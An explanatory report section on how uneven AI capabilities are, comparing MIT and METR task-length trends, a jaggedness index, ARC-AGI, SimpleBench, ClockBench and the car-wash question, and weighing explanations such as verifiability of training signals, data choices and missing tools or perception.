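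Data from Mertens and colleagues fit a "rising tides" picture of automation, in which success rises gradually on short and long tasks together. They contrast this with "crashing waves", in which models go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on tasks of a certain length, and then on longer ones. The 2025 models did better than those of 2023 and 2024 by about the same amount at every task length, and most job families improved by similar amounts. Larger models, however, beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks.

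### Why is the MIT slope so flat?

When Mertens and colleagues reanalysed METR's data with their method, they got a slope four times as steep as in their own data. Noise in the workers' time estimates probably doesn't account for the whole difference. They calculated that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to do so, whereas METR's figures imply that its researchers' guesses are typically wrong by a factor of about two. Dropping the shortest tasks from METR's data also barely changed its slope. Mertens and colleagues think the difference more likely arises because METR's tasks have definite right answers, while many office tasks don't.

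Another possibility is that the raters missed mistakes, as the graders of the consultants' memos did. The raters judged a text of at most 700 words on an assignment that might take a person days, and nobody had to use the result. If longer assignments leave more room for mistakes a reader can't see, ratings would make long tasks look easier for models than they are.

The assignments also left out work that requires opening files, navigating software or going back and forth with colleagues. Computer use had the shortest horizon of any domain in METR's study, so the MIT data may exclude some of the tasks that will take longest to automate.

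### What a flat slope implies for the residual tail

In the MIT data, the length of task that models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. METR's figure since 2024 is almost the same, at 89 days (about 2.9 months). But the two rates describe very different progress, because task length hardly affects success in the MIT data, so doubling it means little. Mertens and colleagues make this point about their own data and prefer to measure progress by success rates.

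Under the formula, each doubling of the time horizon multiplies the odds of success on a task of fixed length by 2^k. With METR's doubling time and a *k* of 0.6, the odds grow about 5.5-fold a year, compared with about 1.4-fold with the MIT figures. Accordingly, the failure rate in the MIT data halved only every 2.2 to 2.8 years.

Going from 90% to 99% success means raising the odds from 9 to 99, a factor of 11. That would take between six and seven years at the MIT pace and about a year and a half at METR's. This rough estimate assumes that both trends continue and that the logistic curve still holds near 100%, where neither study has much data. How much of the work a 90% success rate automates also depends on which tasks fail. People can do the failed tasks themselves if a model always fails on the same tenth, but they may have to check everything if its failures are scattered.

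Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030, models will do most of the tasks they studied to a minimally sufficient standard 88% to 97% of the time. The forecast in the April version was 80% to 95% by 2029, according to ZDNET's *New MIT jobs report* (2026). The researchers suggest that models could succeed nearly every time at the standard of an average worker by 2035, but stress that this date is much less certain. They consider their forecasts optimistic about speed because they assume that recent progress will continue, even though the supply of computing power may not keep growing as fast.

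The flat slope weakens the idea that tasks reach their automation thresholds one after another in order of length, since long tasks improve along with short ones. But it also supports the argument for a slow finish, because failures remain at every length and removing the last of them takes years at the measured pace. The MIT data are a loose guide to AI research, which involves running code and experiments instead of answering a self-contained question. In the closest job family, computer and mathematical work, models succeeded on 55.6% of tasks, and success fell slightly faster with length than across all tasks.

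## Have the weak spots narrowed as models grew and learned to reason?

The second step of the argument for a slow finish is that unevenness persists from one generation of models to the next. A list of failures from a single year can't show this, so checking it requires measuring the same abilities repeatedly. The jaggedness index of Morris and colleagues is one way to summarise such measurements.

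### A number for unevenness

Tests have different scales, so the calculation first converts each score to a human scale. It takes the model's score *x* on a task, subtracts the average human score μ, and divides by σ, the standard deviation of people's scores, which measures how widely they spread around the average:

z = (x − μ) / σ

A *z* of +1 means that the model did better than about 84% of people, if human scores follow a bell curve. A *z* above 3 counts as 3, and one below −3 counts as −3. The index *J* is the standard deviation of the model's *z* values over all *N* tasks, where *m* is their mean:

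J = √( ((z₁ − m)² + … + (z_N − m)²) / N )

With only two tasks, *J* is half the distance between the two *z* values.

Morris and colleagues work through an example with two Google models and two tests. AIME is a 15-question mathematics contest for American school students who did well in an earlier round. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new case.

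| | Human average (standard deviation) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, questions right | 6.24 (3.5) | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| AIME 2025, *z* | | +1.99 | +2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1, puzzles solved | 64.2% (22.8) | 41% | 75% |
| ARC-AGI-1, *z* | | −1.02 | +0.47 |
| Jaggedness index *J* | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than about 97% of the contest's entrants but worse than about 84% of the people who tried the puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, was above average on both. It improved slightly at mathematics and a lot at the puzzles, so the index fell by 0.6.

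Morris and colleagues offer this as an illustration of the method, and two tests are far too few to describe a model's whole profile. They also mix two human baselines, treating the contest entrants as experts but comparing the puzzle scores with people in general. Most adults would get almost nothing right on AIME, so if average adults were the baseline for mathematics too, both models would reach the cap of +3 on it. Their indices would then be about 2.0 and 1.3, both higher than in the example, though the index would still fall.

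Both tests also have a maximum score. A model with perfect marks would have a *z* of +2.50 on AIME and +1.57 on ARC-AGI-1, which gives a *J* of 0.47. Any model close to full marks on both will have a *J* near that value, however uneven its other abilities are. This pair of tests has little room left to show a change, since the best score so far on ARC-AGI-1 is 99%, according to Epoch AI's benchmark comparison page *Gemini 3 Pro*.

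The cap at 3 has a similar effect. A model that was five standard deviations above people at coding and twelve above them at mathematics would have a *z* of 3 for both, so it would count as perfectly smooth on the index. Morris and colleagues suggest the cap because a few extreme strengths would otherwise dominate the index. The cap matters little for the question of the last tasks, because a model five standard deviations ahead of people leaves them no more work than one twelve ahead.

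The index is also a poor measure of the residual tail. Gemini 3 Pro has a *J* of 0.91 but no weak spot on these two tests, while a model with *z* values of +0.3 and −0.3 would have a *J* of only 0.3 and still have a weak spot. The lowest *z* in the profile is more informative. In this example it rose from −1.02 to +0.47.

Morris and colleagues nevertheless expect jaggedness to last, and describe it as a structural property of current model designs and of how companies scale them up. They concede that it may be temporary if a sufficiently advanced system could direct its own learning at whatever it did badly. Their paper has no measurement that decides between these views. Tests that stayed the same while models changed come closer to doing so.

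### Tests that people find easy

François Chollet, then a Google engineer, published the first set of ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019. ARC Prize, the foundation that maintains the series, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 a year later. Each version is meant to be solvable by people without special knowledge but hard for the AI systems of its day.

OpenAI's o3 solved about 3% of ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. Epoch AI lists scores of 5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro that June and 31% for Gemini 3 Pro that November. By September 2026 the best score was 95%, which OpenAI itself reported for GPT-6 Astra.

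ARC-AGI-3 replaced the still puzzles with small games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Players are scored on how many actions they need compared with people. When the test appeared in March 2026, the best of the leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to R&D World, a trade publication. Human testers had shown that every game could be solved. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% on a harness that uses OpenAI's own tools for managing what the model remembers.

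Both scores come from ARC Prize's runs of the same model, so the 37-point gap between them doesn't reflect progress over time. According to R&D World, OpenAI's adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one call to the next. The lower score on the standard harness may therefore be partly due to missing memory rather than missing ability. The standard score is still fairer for comparing companies, because every model runs in the same software. The score on the better harness matters more for judging whether people are still needed, because anyone who wanted the work done would use that harness.

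With the adapter, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels it completed, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found what it calls a "binary-like pattern", in which a model that has worked out a game's rules plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected models to need much more trial and error than people to solve games. If other weak spots follow this pattern, a model would spend little time being only partly competent at a task, though games with fixed rules may be a special case.

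SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions in plain text about everyday situations, many of them trick questions. Its website used to say that people with a high-school education outperformed every model, but a copy from November 2026 has that claim crossed out, along with the words "Still Surpasses" in the headline about human reasoning. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, scored 41.7%, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 76.4% in November 2025. The newest scores, from a second-hand summary of the leaderboard on the website Tabbit, are 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 86.5% for GPT-6 Astra Pro, compared with 83.7% for people.

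The human score is less certain than the models' scores. It comes from nine people who each answered 25 questions, or 225 answers in all. With so few answers, chance alone could move the average by about five points either way, and more if the nine differed much in ability. So the best models have probably caught up with people like these nine, but the data can't show that they are ahead. The gap between the models and people lasted about two years.

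ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, is the one on which people still lead. In September 2025 its creator, Alek Safar, tested eleven models and five people on 180 clock faces. The people read 89.1% of them correctly and the best model read 13.3% (Illingworth, 2026, *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs*). The typical error was three minutes for people and an hour for the best model. By September 2026 the leaderboard had grown to 36 models, and GPT-5.6 Sol read 66.7% of the clocks correctly at its highest setting, compared with 90.7% for people.

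Between those dates, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index reported that the best model, GPT-5.4, read analogue clocks correctly about half the time, compared with 90.1% for people. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked lowest, according to a short news item on the report, *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time* (Agarwal, 2026). Yet Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about twelve hours on METR's tasks.

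| Test | People | Earlier score | Best score by autumn 2026 | Time between the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | can solve the puzzles | 3% | 95% | 16 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | can solve every game | 0.5% | 62.7% (99.9% with OpenAI's adapter) | under 6 months |
| SimpleBench | 83.7% | 41.7% | 86.6% | about 2 years |
| ClockBench | 90.7% | 13.3% | 66.7% | 12 months, gap still open |

We can compare these gains with those on the job tasks in the MIT study by using the odds of success, which grew about 1.4-fold a year in that study. On ARC-AGI-2, the odds rose about 600-fold in 16 months, from 1 in 32 to 19 to 1. They grew 13-fold in a year on ClockBench and about threefold a year on SimpleBench. The comparison is rough because these figures follow the best model at each date, while the MIT rate comes from a broad set of models. Still, it suggests that a particular, well-known weak spot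 can close much faster than the average failure rate in office work falls.

These scores are weak evidence of how far each gain extends. GPT-6 Astra almost completed ARC-AGI-3 but fell far short of people on Humanity's Sixth Sense, the questions about ordinary photographs and clips. Clocks are another example. *It's Always 10:10* (Cazzaniga, 2026) tested whether image generators could draw three clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. All three were right in 34% of the images from the 20 current models. Adding a drawn example of a dial to the request raised this to 75%. Image generators are different systems from the models on ClockBench, so this doesn't show that a single model failed to carry a skill over. But anyone tracking "AI can't tell the time" as a single weak spot would need at least two tests, one for reading clocks and one for drawing them.

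### Size or reasoning?

As models grew larger, companies also began training them to reason, and the two changes could affect a model's capability profile differently. Morris and colleagues suggest that more varied training text might smooth the profile, while reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, the automatic checks used in reasoning training, might make it more jagged by pushing a model towards specific goals. They present this as something to investigate.

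The best-known evidence on size predates reasoning models. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in Nature in 2024 by Lexin Zhou and colleagues, compared smaller and larger versions of OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open model BLOOM on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions. It also examined the effect of "shaping up", the paper's term for training a model to follow instructions and respond to human feedback. Questions that people found easier were generally easier for the models too. But even on the easiest questions, the larger, shaped-up models made mistakes, and people could not be relied on to catch them.

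The older models often avoided questions they couldn't answer. The newer ones more often gave a plausible wrong answer, and people checking the answers to hard questions frequently missed the errors. So although the models became more capable, there was no set of easy questions for which users could safely stop checking the answers. This is different from the claim that large models were worse at easy questions, which readers might infer from the title.

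Nobody seems to have repeated Zhou's study with reasoning models. The closest test is Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, on which the best current models answered nearly all the elementary questions correctly at least once, but not every time. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, notes that no Google model came first, so the test doesn't appear to favor its maker. Because it uses different questions and doesn't include smaller versions of the same models, it can't be used to calculate how much Zhou's gap has shrunk. Still, its results suggest a milder version of Zhou's conclusion, that errors on easy questions have become rare but haven't disappeared.

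Separating size from reasoning requires two models that differ in only one of them, and companies seldom release such pairs. An older copy of the ClockBench leaderboard, from late 2025, contains a few that come close:

| Models compared | Main difference | Clocks read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5 (high setting) | size | 3.9%, 8.9%, 11.1% |
| Qwen 3-VL 235B, Instruct and Thinking versions | reasoning training | 39.4%, 14.4% |
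| GPT-5 Chat and GPT-5 (high setting) | reasoning | 32.8%, 11.1% |
| GPT-5 (high setting) and GPT-5 Pro | more reasoning per question | 11.1%, 11.1% |

Larger versions of GPT-5 read more clocks, but the differences are small. The three sizes read about 7, 16 and 20 of 180 clocks correctly, and the step from 16 to 20 could be luck. Reasoning went with lower scores in the cleanest comparison, which is between two versions of the same size from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models. The version that answers directly read about 71 clocks and the one trained to reason read about 26, a difference far too large for chance. When the test first appeared, The Decoder reported that changing how much the models reasoned made little difference.

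A year later, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting was the best at reading clocks, so reasoning models can do this well. The leaderboard can't show whether something else in the newer models outweighed the handicap or the handicap came from how companies trained their first reasoning models.

More reasoning helped a little on SimpleBench, where GPT-5 Pro scored 61.6% and the ordinary GPT-5 at its high setting scored 56.7%. On ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, the gains came in models that had both grown larger and learned to reason, and the published results include no pair of models that would separate the two effects. Greater size also did little for Claude Fable 5 on open-ended business cases.

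### Why new tests keep turning up weak spots

As these gaps closed, researchers also built new tests on which models did badly. The steady supply of such tests doesn't prove that weak spots persist, because the way researchers build tests would produce it almost regardless of what the models could do.

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions launched in January 2025. Its creators asked specialists around the world for questions, tested each one on several leading models, and automatically rejected any that the models got right. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports that more than 70,000 attempts at writing questions produced about 13,000 that the models got wrong. Reviewers then narrowed these to the final 2,500. The best model at launch, OpenAI's o1, scored 8.3%.

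That score measures how o1 did on questions chosen because models failed them, so it doesn't show how common such failures were. Specialists who were trying to write questions beyond the models' reach succeeded in only about 19% of their attempts, a figure that does reflect this and gives a very different impression of the same models.

Suppose that models fail a fifth of all easy questions in one year and one in a thousand a few years later. To build a test from 500 questions that models fail, a team has to screen 2,500 questions in the first year and half a million in the later one. If the team is patient enough, or has an AI system write the candidate questions, it can build the same kind of test both times. Models will score equally badly on both tests, even though the failures have become two hundred times rarer. Low scores on a new test therefore show only that some failures remain.

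Building a test from a model's failures can also make progress look too fast. If a model has a 95% chance of answering each easy question correctly and its mistakes are random, a researcher who asks it 10,000 questions will find about 500 that it got wrong. The model's score on a test made of those 500 is zero by construction, but if the researcher asks them again, the same model will get about 95% right. Some of the early gains on any test built this way will come from this effect. It can't explain a rise from 3% to 95%, because systematic failures make up most of a gap that large, but it could exaggerate a modest improvement.

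Models can also appear to progress because companies know what to train on once a test is published. Illingworth credits the rapid improvement in clock reading to this. A clock face has a right answer, and anybody can generate as many labelled examples as they like. Models may then improve at the published task without improving at similar ones. The improvement is still useful to anyone who needs a clock read, but a weak spot removed by targeted training isn't evidence that the others will disappear too.

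Not every low score comes from selecting questions that models fail. The listed rules for Humanity's Sixth Sense, for example, don't include that kind of selection, though the researchers did choose a subject, intuitive questions about pictures, where they had reason to expect trouble. A weak spot in that subject is real, but it doesn't show whether such subjects are becoming fewer.

Answering this question would take a list of tasks chosen before anyone sees how models do on them. The list could come from a description of human abilities or of a kind of work, such as the Labor Department's 232 work activities. Researchers would draw questions at random from each entry, time or score people on the same questions, keep the questions private, and run every new generation of models on all of them. They could then count the entries on which models fall below people to see whether weak spots are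 disappearing. Without a fixed list, researchers stop tracking gaps that have closed and move on to the next failure, so the number of open gaps never seems to fall.

Mertens and colleagues' study of job tasks comes closest to answering this question, because they didn't choose tasks that the tested models had failed. Models improved by similar amounts in most job families, so the gaps between families changed little. But the tasks they left out probably include some of the weakest areas. They also tested no models from after August 2025, so the study misses most of the gains on ARC-AGI-2 and ClockBench. Models seem to have improved a lot since then. The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on complete freelance projects. According to Epoch AI's page, Gemini 3 Pro scored 1% on it in November 2025, and the best score is now 41%.

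### Gaps in taste and judgement

Mollick's November 2026 account of Claude Fable 5.2 is useful because he had described the same kind of unevenness a year and a half earlier. In April 2025 he called o3 and Gemini 2.5, which scored 3% and 5% on ARC-AGI-2, "Jagged AGI" (artificial general intelligence). He thought they were superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but so unreliable that users often needed expertise to find out where to trust them (quoted in Willison, 2025).

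In One Useful Thing, Mollick defines AGI as an AI that is as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and says that Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. For one of several large requests, it turned a small keyboard with light-up keys, for which he could find no public instructions, into a game console with six games, which worked on the first attempt. Asked to launch a business, it considered 22 ideas and chose a service that uses the agendas of 201 local governments to tell equipment sellers about upcoming public projects. Mollick would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of his MBA students, but he stopped before finding out whether the model could run the business.

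The gaps showed most clearly when Mollick asked the model to rebuild a literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick and other AI systems checked the result and found no major errors. But the first version was a fifteen-week website with tests, which he thought accurate but joyless. When he asked for something beautiful, the model made a children's game about ringing bells. It also wrote confident explanations of why a poem's rhythm mattered without looking at what Auden had said about the poem. The model fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it hadn't identified any of them itself.

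His research example, the study of company filing fees, went wrong in a similar way. He had a second AI model, GPT-6 Pro, review the draft, and it twice found problems. Fixing them made the paper more convoluted, which led to further rounds of changes. The reviews caught mistakes but didn't show what to leave out.

In terms of Amdahl's law, this kind of work could be a small leftover, since Mollick gave short comments and the model did the rest. But the attention it takes to notice that a comment is needed is harder to reduce, because he had to look over the whole product each time, which is a lot to review for a 182-page paper.

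It is less certain that these are weak spots at all. Mollick can't always tell whether problems like those with the Auden course came from the model's taste, his own failure to say what he wanted, or a real weakness. A person given the same vague instruction might also have built a plain course website, but there is no human baseline to check this against. Mollick also chose the tasks himself and didn't run earlier models on them. His two accounts record how one attentive user's complaints changed, from not knowing where a model would fail to disliking some of what it made.

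Experimental History's *Infinite midwit* disputes that this part of the gap has changed, calling the hole in AI's abilities "as big as it was in 2022". The essay separates problems with clear boundaries and checkable answers from vague ones, such as how to live a good life, and says AI has mastered only the first kind. The author, a writer, bases this mainly on the models' prose, which he finds grammatically faultless but lacking whatever makes writing good.

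The essay's explanation, that nobody can train or validate this second kind of intelligence, also makes its claim hard to test. If taste can't be scored, nobody can show that the gap has stayed the same size since 2022. Blind comparison would partly solve this, because judges can say which of two essays or course designs they prefer without defining taste, as the graders of the consultants' shoe project did in 2023. Researchers could give the same briefs to people and to models from each year, and count how often judges prefer the human work.

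## Why do models fail at tasks people find simple?

Models may also lack taste partly because it is hard to score. Companies train models most on skills that a computer can check, so models get less practice at other skills. Researchers have proposed several other causes of weak spots, and the cause affects how long the last research tasks will take to automate because it determines what would fix the weakness. A company can buy missing training data, but a flaw in how models learn might last until someone finds a better way to train them.

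### Skills that a computer can check

Karpathy is the best-known advocate of this explanation. In reasoning training, a model attempts a problem many times, an automatic check grades each attempt, and training makes the steps of the successful attempts more likely. Karpathy compares this to practice. In a post quoted by Willison (2025), he says the model must be able to restart a task and attempt it many times, and something must automatically reward the good attempts.

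Programming meets all three conditions, since a test passes or fails in seconds and a failed attempt uses only computing time. Advice to a chief executive meets none of them well. The company can't go back and try different advice, the results take years, and people will disagree about what caused them. According to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, Karpathy uses this difference to explain why models have gained more in code and mathematics than in writing or consulting.

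The evidence for Karpathy's account is weaker than its popularity suggests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that several measures of progress sped up around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024, as the account predicts. But Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify, and it calls for more benchmarks outside programming and mathematics. Without those benchmarks, nobody can compare progress on tasks that are easy to verify with progress on tasks that are hard to verify.

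The MIT job tasks allow a rough check of Karpathy's argument, with mixed results. Legal work had the lowest success rate, which fits his argument, but computer and mathematical work was also below average, although it should have gained the most. This is weak evidence against him, because the models answered in text and couldn't run code, and workers in some occupations may have marked more strictly than workers in others.

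If Karpathy is right, a weak spot should close soon after someone builds an easy way to check the work, and should persist where checking is slow or disputed. A checker that worked in every domain would remove that limit. In summer 2025, OpenAI was rumoured to have such a "universal verifier", but nothing concrete had been released when The Decoder covered Karpathy's argument the following year.

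Difficulty in checking answers can't fully explain why models fail at simple tasks. Models have failed to compare 9.11 with 9.9 and to read clocks, even though a program can check both answers instantly.

### Skills that developers chose to train

Karpathy has since widened his account to include what companies decide to train on. Dubach reports in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* that, in an April 2026 talk, Karpathy called it "insane" that Claude Opus 4.7 could restructure a program of a hundred thousand lines and still tell him to walk to a car wash. Karpathy also cites chess, at which GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3.5, and attributes the improvement to added chess data rather than a general rise in intelligence. He thinks revenue also influences what companies include, which would favour programming over everyday errands.

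Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, turn this idea into mathematics. Each training step changes the model's parameters in a direction *g* that reduces its training error. For each skill *i* there is also a direction *c_i* that would improve that skill fastest. The share of training effort that goes to skill *i* is

E_i = |c_i · g| / (|c_1 · g| + … + |c_m · g|)

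The product c_i · g is large when the training step points along the direction that matters for skill *i*. The shares of all *m* skills add up to one, so a larger share for coding leaves less for the other skills. Shu and Wei prove that lasting differences in these shares produce uneven gains. They predict that a larger model with the same narrow training will improve overall but stay uneven, and that adding a training objective for a neglected skill will make it improve again.

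Shu and Wei report no experiments, and their main result is close to an assumption. They assume that a skill grows roughly in proportion to its share of the training effort, so uneven growth follows almost automatically. Their analysis of overlap between skills is more useful. When the directions for two skills point the same way, training one also improves the other. The theory does not establish how much real skills overlap, which would largely determine whether companies have to fix weak spots one at a time.

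On this account, a gap closes when someone supplies the missing training data. *How to game the METR plot* describes generating synthetic examples of a known type of task, or paying a data company such as Scale, Mercor or Surge to produce examples. The explanation is hard to test from outside because companies rarely publish what they trained on, so any failure can be attributed to missing data and any improvement to added data.

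### The car that has to be at the car wash

In February 2026, a question spread on social media: if someone wants to wash their car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be there. Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put the question to 53 models for Opper, a company that sells access to many of them. Asked once each, 42 recommended walking, usually because the distance was short and walking saves fuel.

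Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times. Five were right every time, 33 were wrong every time, and 15 varied. Some right answers on the first attempt were flukes. For example, Perplexity's Sonar had recommended driving, arguing that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. In all ten repeat runs, it made the same argument but recommended walking.

Many people got the question wrong too. Of 10,000 people who chose between the same two options, 71.5% correctly said drive. That is better than all but seven of the models, but the question became famous because people were expected to get it right almost every time.

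The common explanation is that a surface cue, the short distance, overrides the goal. Walking is the right answer to most questions about nearby places, so models have seen that pattern many times. *BrainBench* (2026), a set of brainteasers, found that models averaged 40% accuracy on questions with an unstated physical requirement like this one. It attributes the failures to models not applying what they know, since they can state that a car must be present to be washed.

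*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the influence of distance and the goal on models' answers by changing one phrase of the question at a time and measuring how far the answer moved. The best-known figure, from the paper's first version and repeated by R&D World, is that distance outweighed the goal by a factor of 8.7 to 38 in six open models. The revised paper shows that the factor depends heavily on the replacement text. The original range applies when the new phrase contradicts the old one, but the factor is 1.2 to 19 when the new phrase is neutral. The researchers now treat the result as qualitative, so the multiple is best ignored.

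Their better experiment changes only the distance. They asked seven open models about car washes between 10 metres and 100 kilometres away, and about coffee shops at the same distances. For each question they computed a score *s*, the logarithm of the probability of "walk" divided by the probability of "drive". A model that applied the requirement would recommend driving to the car wash at every distance. Instead, the car-wash scores followed the coffee-shop scores, shifted down by a roughly constant amount:

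s_wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) − δ

Here *d* is the distance and δ is the shift, which ranged from 2.0 to 10.1 across models. The need to bring the car acted as one more reason to drive, and a short distance could outweigh it. Six of the seven models recommended walking at 100 metres and switched to driving only between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, was right because it had little preference for walking even when the coffee was 10 metres away. In Wunderlich's test, which used a different wording and distance, it was right in only one of ten attempts. Li and colleagues also measured the probabilities without letting the models reason first, so their curves may not describe how a reasoning model behaves in ordinary use.

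A model may therefore get the car-wash question right only because it leans towards driving. To distinguish this from grasping the hidden requirement, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of scenarios in which a small edit removes that requirement. In one pair, a couch that is too heavy to carry becomes a lamp. A model that has grasped the requirement should change its answer after the edit.

| | Chose the option the requirement calls for, when it applied | Chose the same option when it didn't apply |
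|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |

All ten models tested made the second kind of mistake more often than the first. The human figures overstate human performance because the researchers used the same ratings to choose which scenarios to keep. Even so, the table shows that a benchmark with only hidden-requirement questions would overrate Claude Opus 4.6, which had a perfect score on those.

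Models also still make the original mistake. When an object had to be present, as a car must be at a car wash, the ten models were right 73% of the time on average, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of requirement. GPT-5.4 was right 47% of the time.

Changing the prompt did little to help. Li and colleagues tried three prompts on four models, including one that asked the model to list the conditions for reaching the goal. Only one of the twelve combinations clearly improved results, by about four percentage points. A fourth prompt asked models to imagine that the key resource was missing. With this prompt, DeepSeek R1 treated the resource as required in many scenarios where it wasn't.

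A company could easily train a model to answer the viral question correctly, but the model might learn only to say "drive". The next model may also still fail a question that its predecessor passed. Claude Opus 4.6 answered correctly ten times out of ten in Wunderlich's test, and two months later its successor told Karpathy to walk. This is an anecdote, and Karpathy may have used different wording or settings, but it shows why one famous question is a poor way to track a weakness.

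### Rules learned from examples

Large models are hard to study because nobody outside the companies that build them knows exactly what data they were trained on. Two researchers avoided this problem by training small models on tasks they designed.

In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small language model from scratch to solve the 15 puzzle by imitating a conventional algorithm. In this puzzle, a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. The model learned from the algorithm's solutions to a million random boards, each written as a line of symbols giving the starting board and then the tile that moves at each step. It matched the algorithm's moves exactly on 2,996 of 3,000 new boards, and solved two of the other four by a different route.

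The model then failed on a board that was one move from completion and on a finished board, which it should have left alone. In both cases it made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It assigned its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%, so its confidence did not indicate that they were wrong.

The failure comes from the training data. The puzzle has about ten trillion possible boards, and only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random starting boards probably included none that close. People instead start with easy boards and work up to hard ones.

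Every solution in the training data passes through a board that is one move from completion, so the model had handled that position a million times, but always after a long list of moves and never as a starting board. It had learned to continue a certain kind of text, and this solved the puzzle only when the text began in the usual way. The problem looks easy to fix, since the algorithm can solve as many easy boards as anyone wants to add to the training data.

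Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, found a kind of failure that extra examples didn't reliably fix. He trained small networks of about 40,000 parameters on a game with two rules. In each round the network receives four records, each of which puts a weight into one of five slots. The lower rule adds up the weights in each slot. The upper rule uses only the total in slot 1, which counts as low, neutral or high. A high total turns a hidden switch on, a low total turns it off, and a neutral total leaves it unchanged. The switch sets the odds of a low or high total in the next round, and the network has to predict those odds.

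The networks' average error was at most 0.0003 bits, compared with 0.0135 bits for a predictor that saw only the current round. But on sequences built to test their memory of the switch, the worst error was about 0.25, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities. On this measure, the true probabilities when the switch is on differ from those when it is off by exactly 0.25, so the worst predictions were about as wrong as if the networks had mistaken one position for the other.

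Tsiokos also trained a simple classifier to read the slot totals from the networks' internal states, to examine what they had learned about the lower rule. It correctly read the total in slot 1, which the networks needed, on 97% to 98% of boards. For the other slots, its accuracy fell during training from about 30% to between 5% and 10%. When the networks mistook one category of slot-1 total for another, the total was almost always near a boundary between categories. In a later set of three runs, 433 of 473 such mistakes involved totals at or next to a boundary, although fewer than 4% of boards have such totals.

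Showing the networks more boards near the boundaries didn't consistently fix these mistakes. Giving them the exact totals nearly eliminated the mistakes, but some networks still failed on particular sequences. Of the 42 long-sequence failures that Tsiokos diagnosed, 19 remain unexplained.

Tsiokos also found that training can destroy a skill. He started with a network that added up the totals correctly in all 1,555 test cases and continued training it only on predicting the odds. After one training step, it got the totals right in 393, 5 and 518 cases in three runs. When he stopped the prediction training from changing the adding network, it still got every total right. Something similar may explain why the reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen model read fewer clocks correctly than the version that answers directly, though nobody has shown this.

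Both experiments used tiny models compared with commercial ones, and Tsiokos says that whether his result carries over is "a test to run". But they show that a model can have very high average accuracy and still fail completely on particular inputs. The two failures may also need different remedies, since Bhatia's model needed different examples, while some of Tsiokos's networks had trouble even when given the right information.

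### Missing senses, memory and tools

Some apparent weak spots come from the product around the model. In a viral video, a TikTok user asked ChatGPT's voice mode to time a mile run and stopped it after a few seconds, and it reported a time of 10 minutes and 12 seconds. R&D World reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the voice model had no tool for starting a timer and that a fix would take "maybe another year". A timer is simple software, so the slow part is connecting it to the model and getting the model to use it.

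Willison points out that the voice mode also ran on an old model, from the GPT-4o era with knowledge up to April 2024, while paying users had far stronger models for programming. Comparing the voice mode with those models exaggerates how uneven any single model is.

A harness can also supply memory. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's adapter. Gaps of this kind can close without new training.

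A harness can't supply perception as easily. August (2026) spent a few hours over several days testing leading models on jigsaw puzzles. As of July 2026, they were "shockingly bad" at them, although the same models could work for hours on security flaws. A program could cut up pictures to make any number of jigsaws with known solutions. If models trained on these still failed, the weakness would probably lie in how they process images. That would be a deeper problem than a lack of practice, and it might also explain the poor scores on ordinary photographs.

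### An attempt to find the causes in METR's tasks

Each of these explanations fits some failures, and it is easy to pick examples that support the one you prefer. In 2026 a researcher with access to METR's task data tried a more systematic test. METR's curve predicts a model's chance of success from how long a task takes people, but *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* stresses that tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty. The researcher looked for what the unexpectedly easy tasks had in common.

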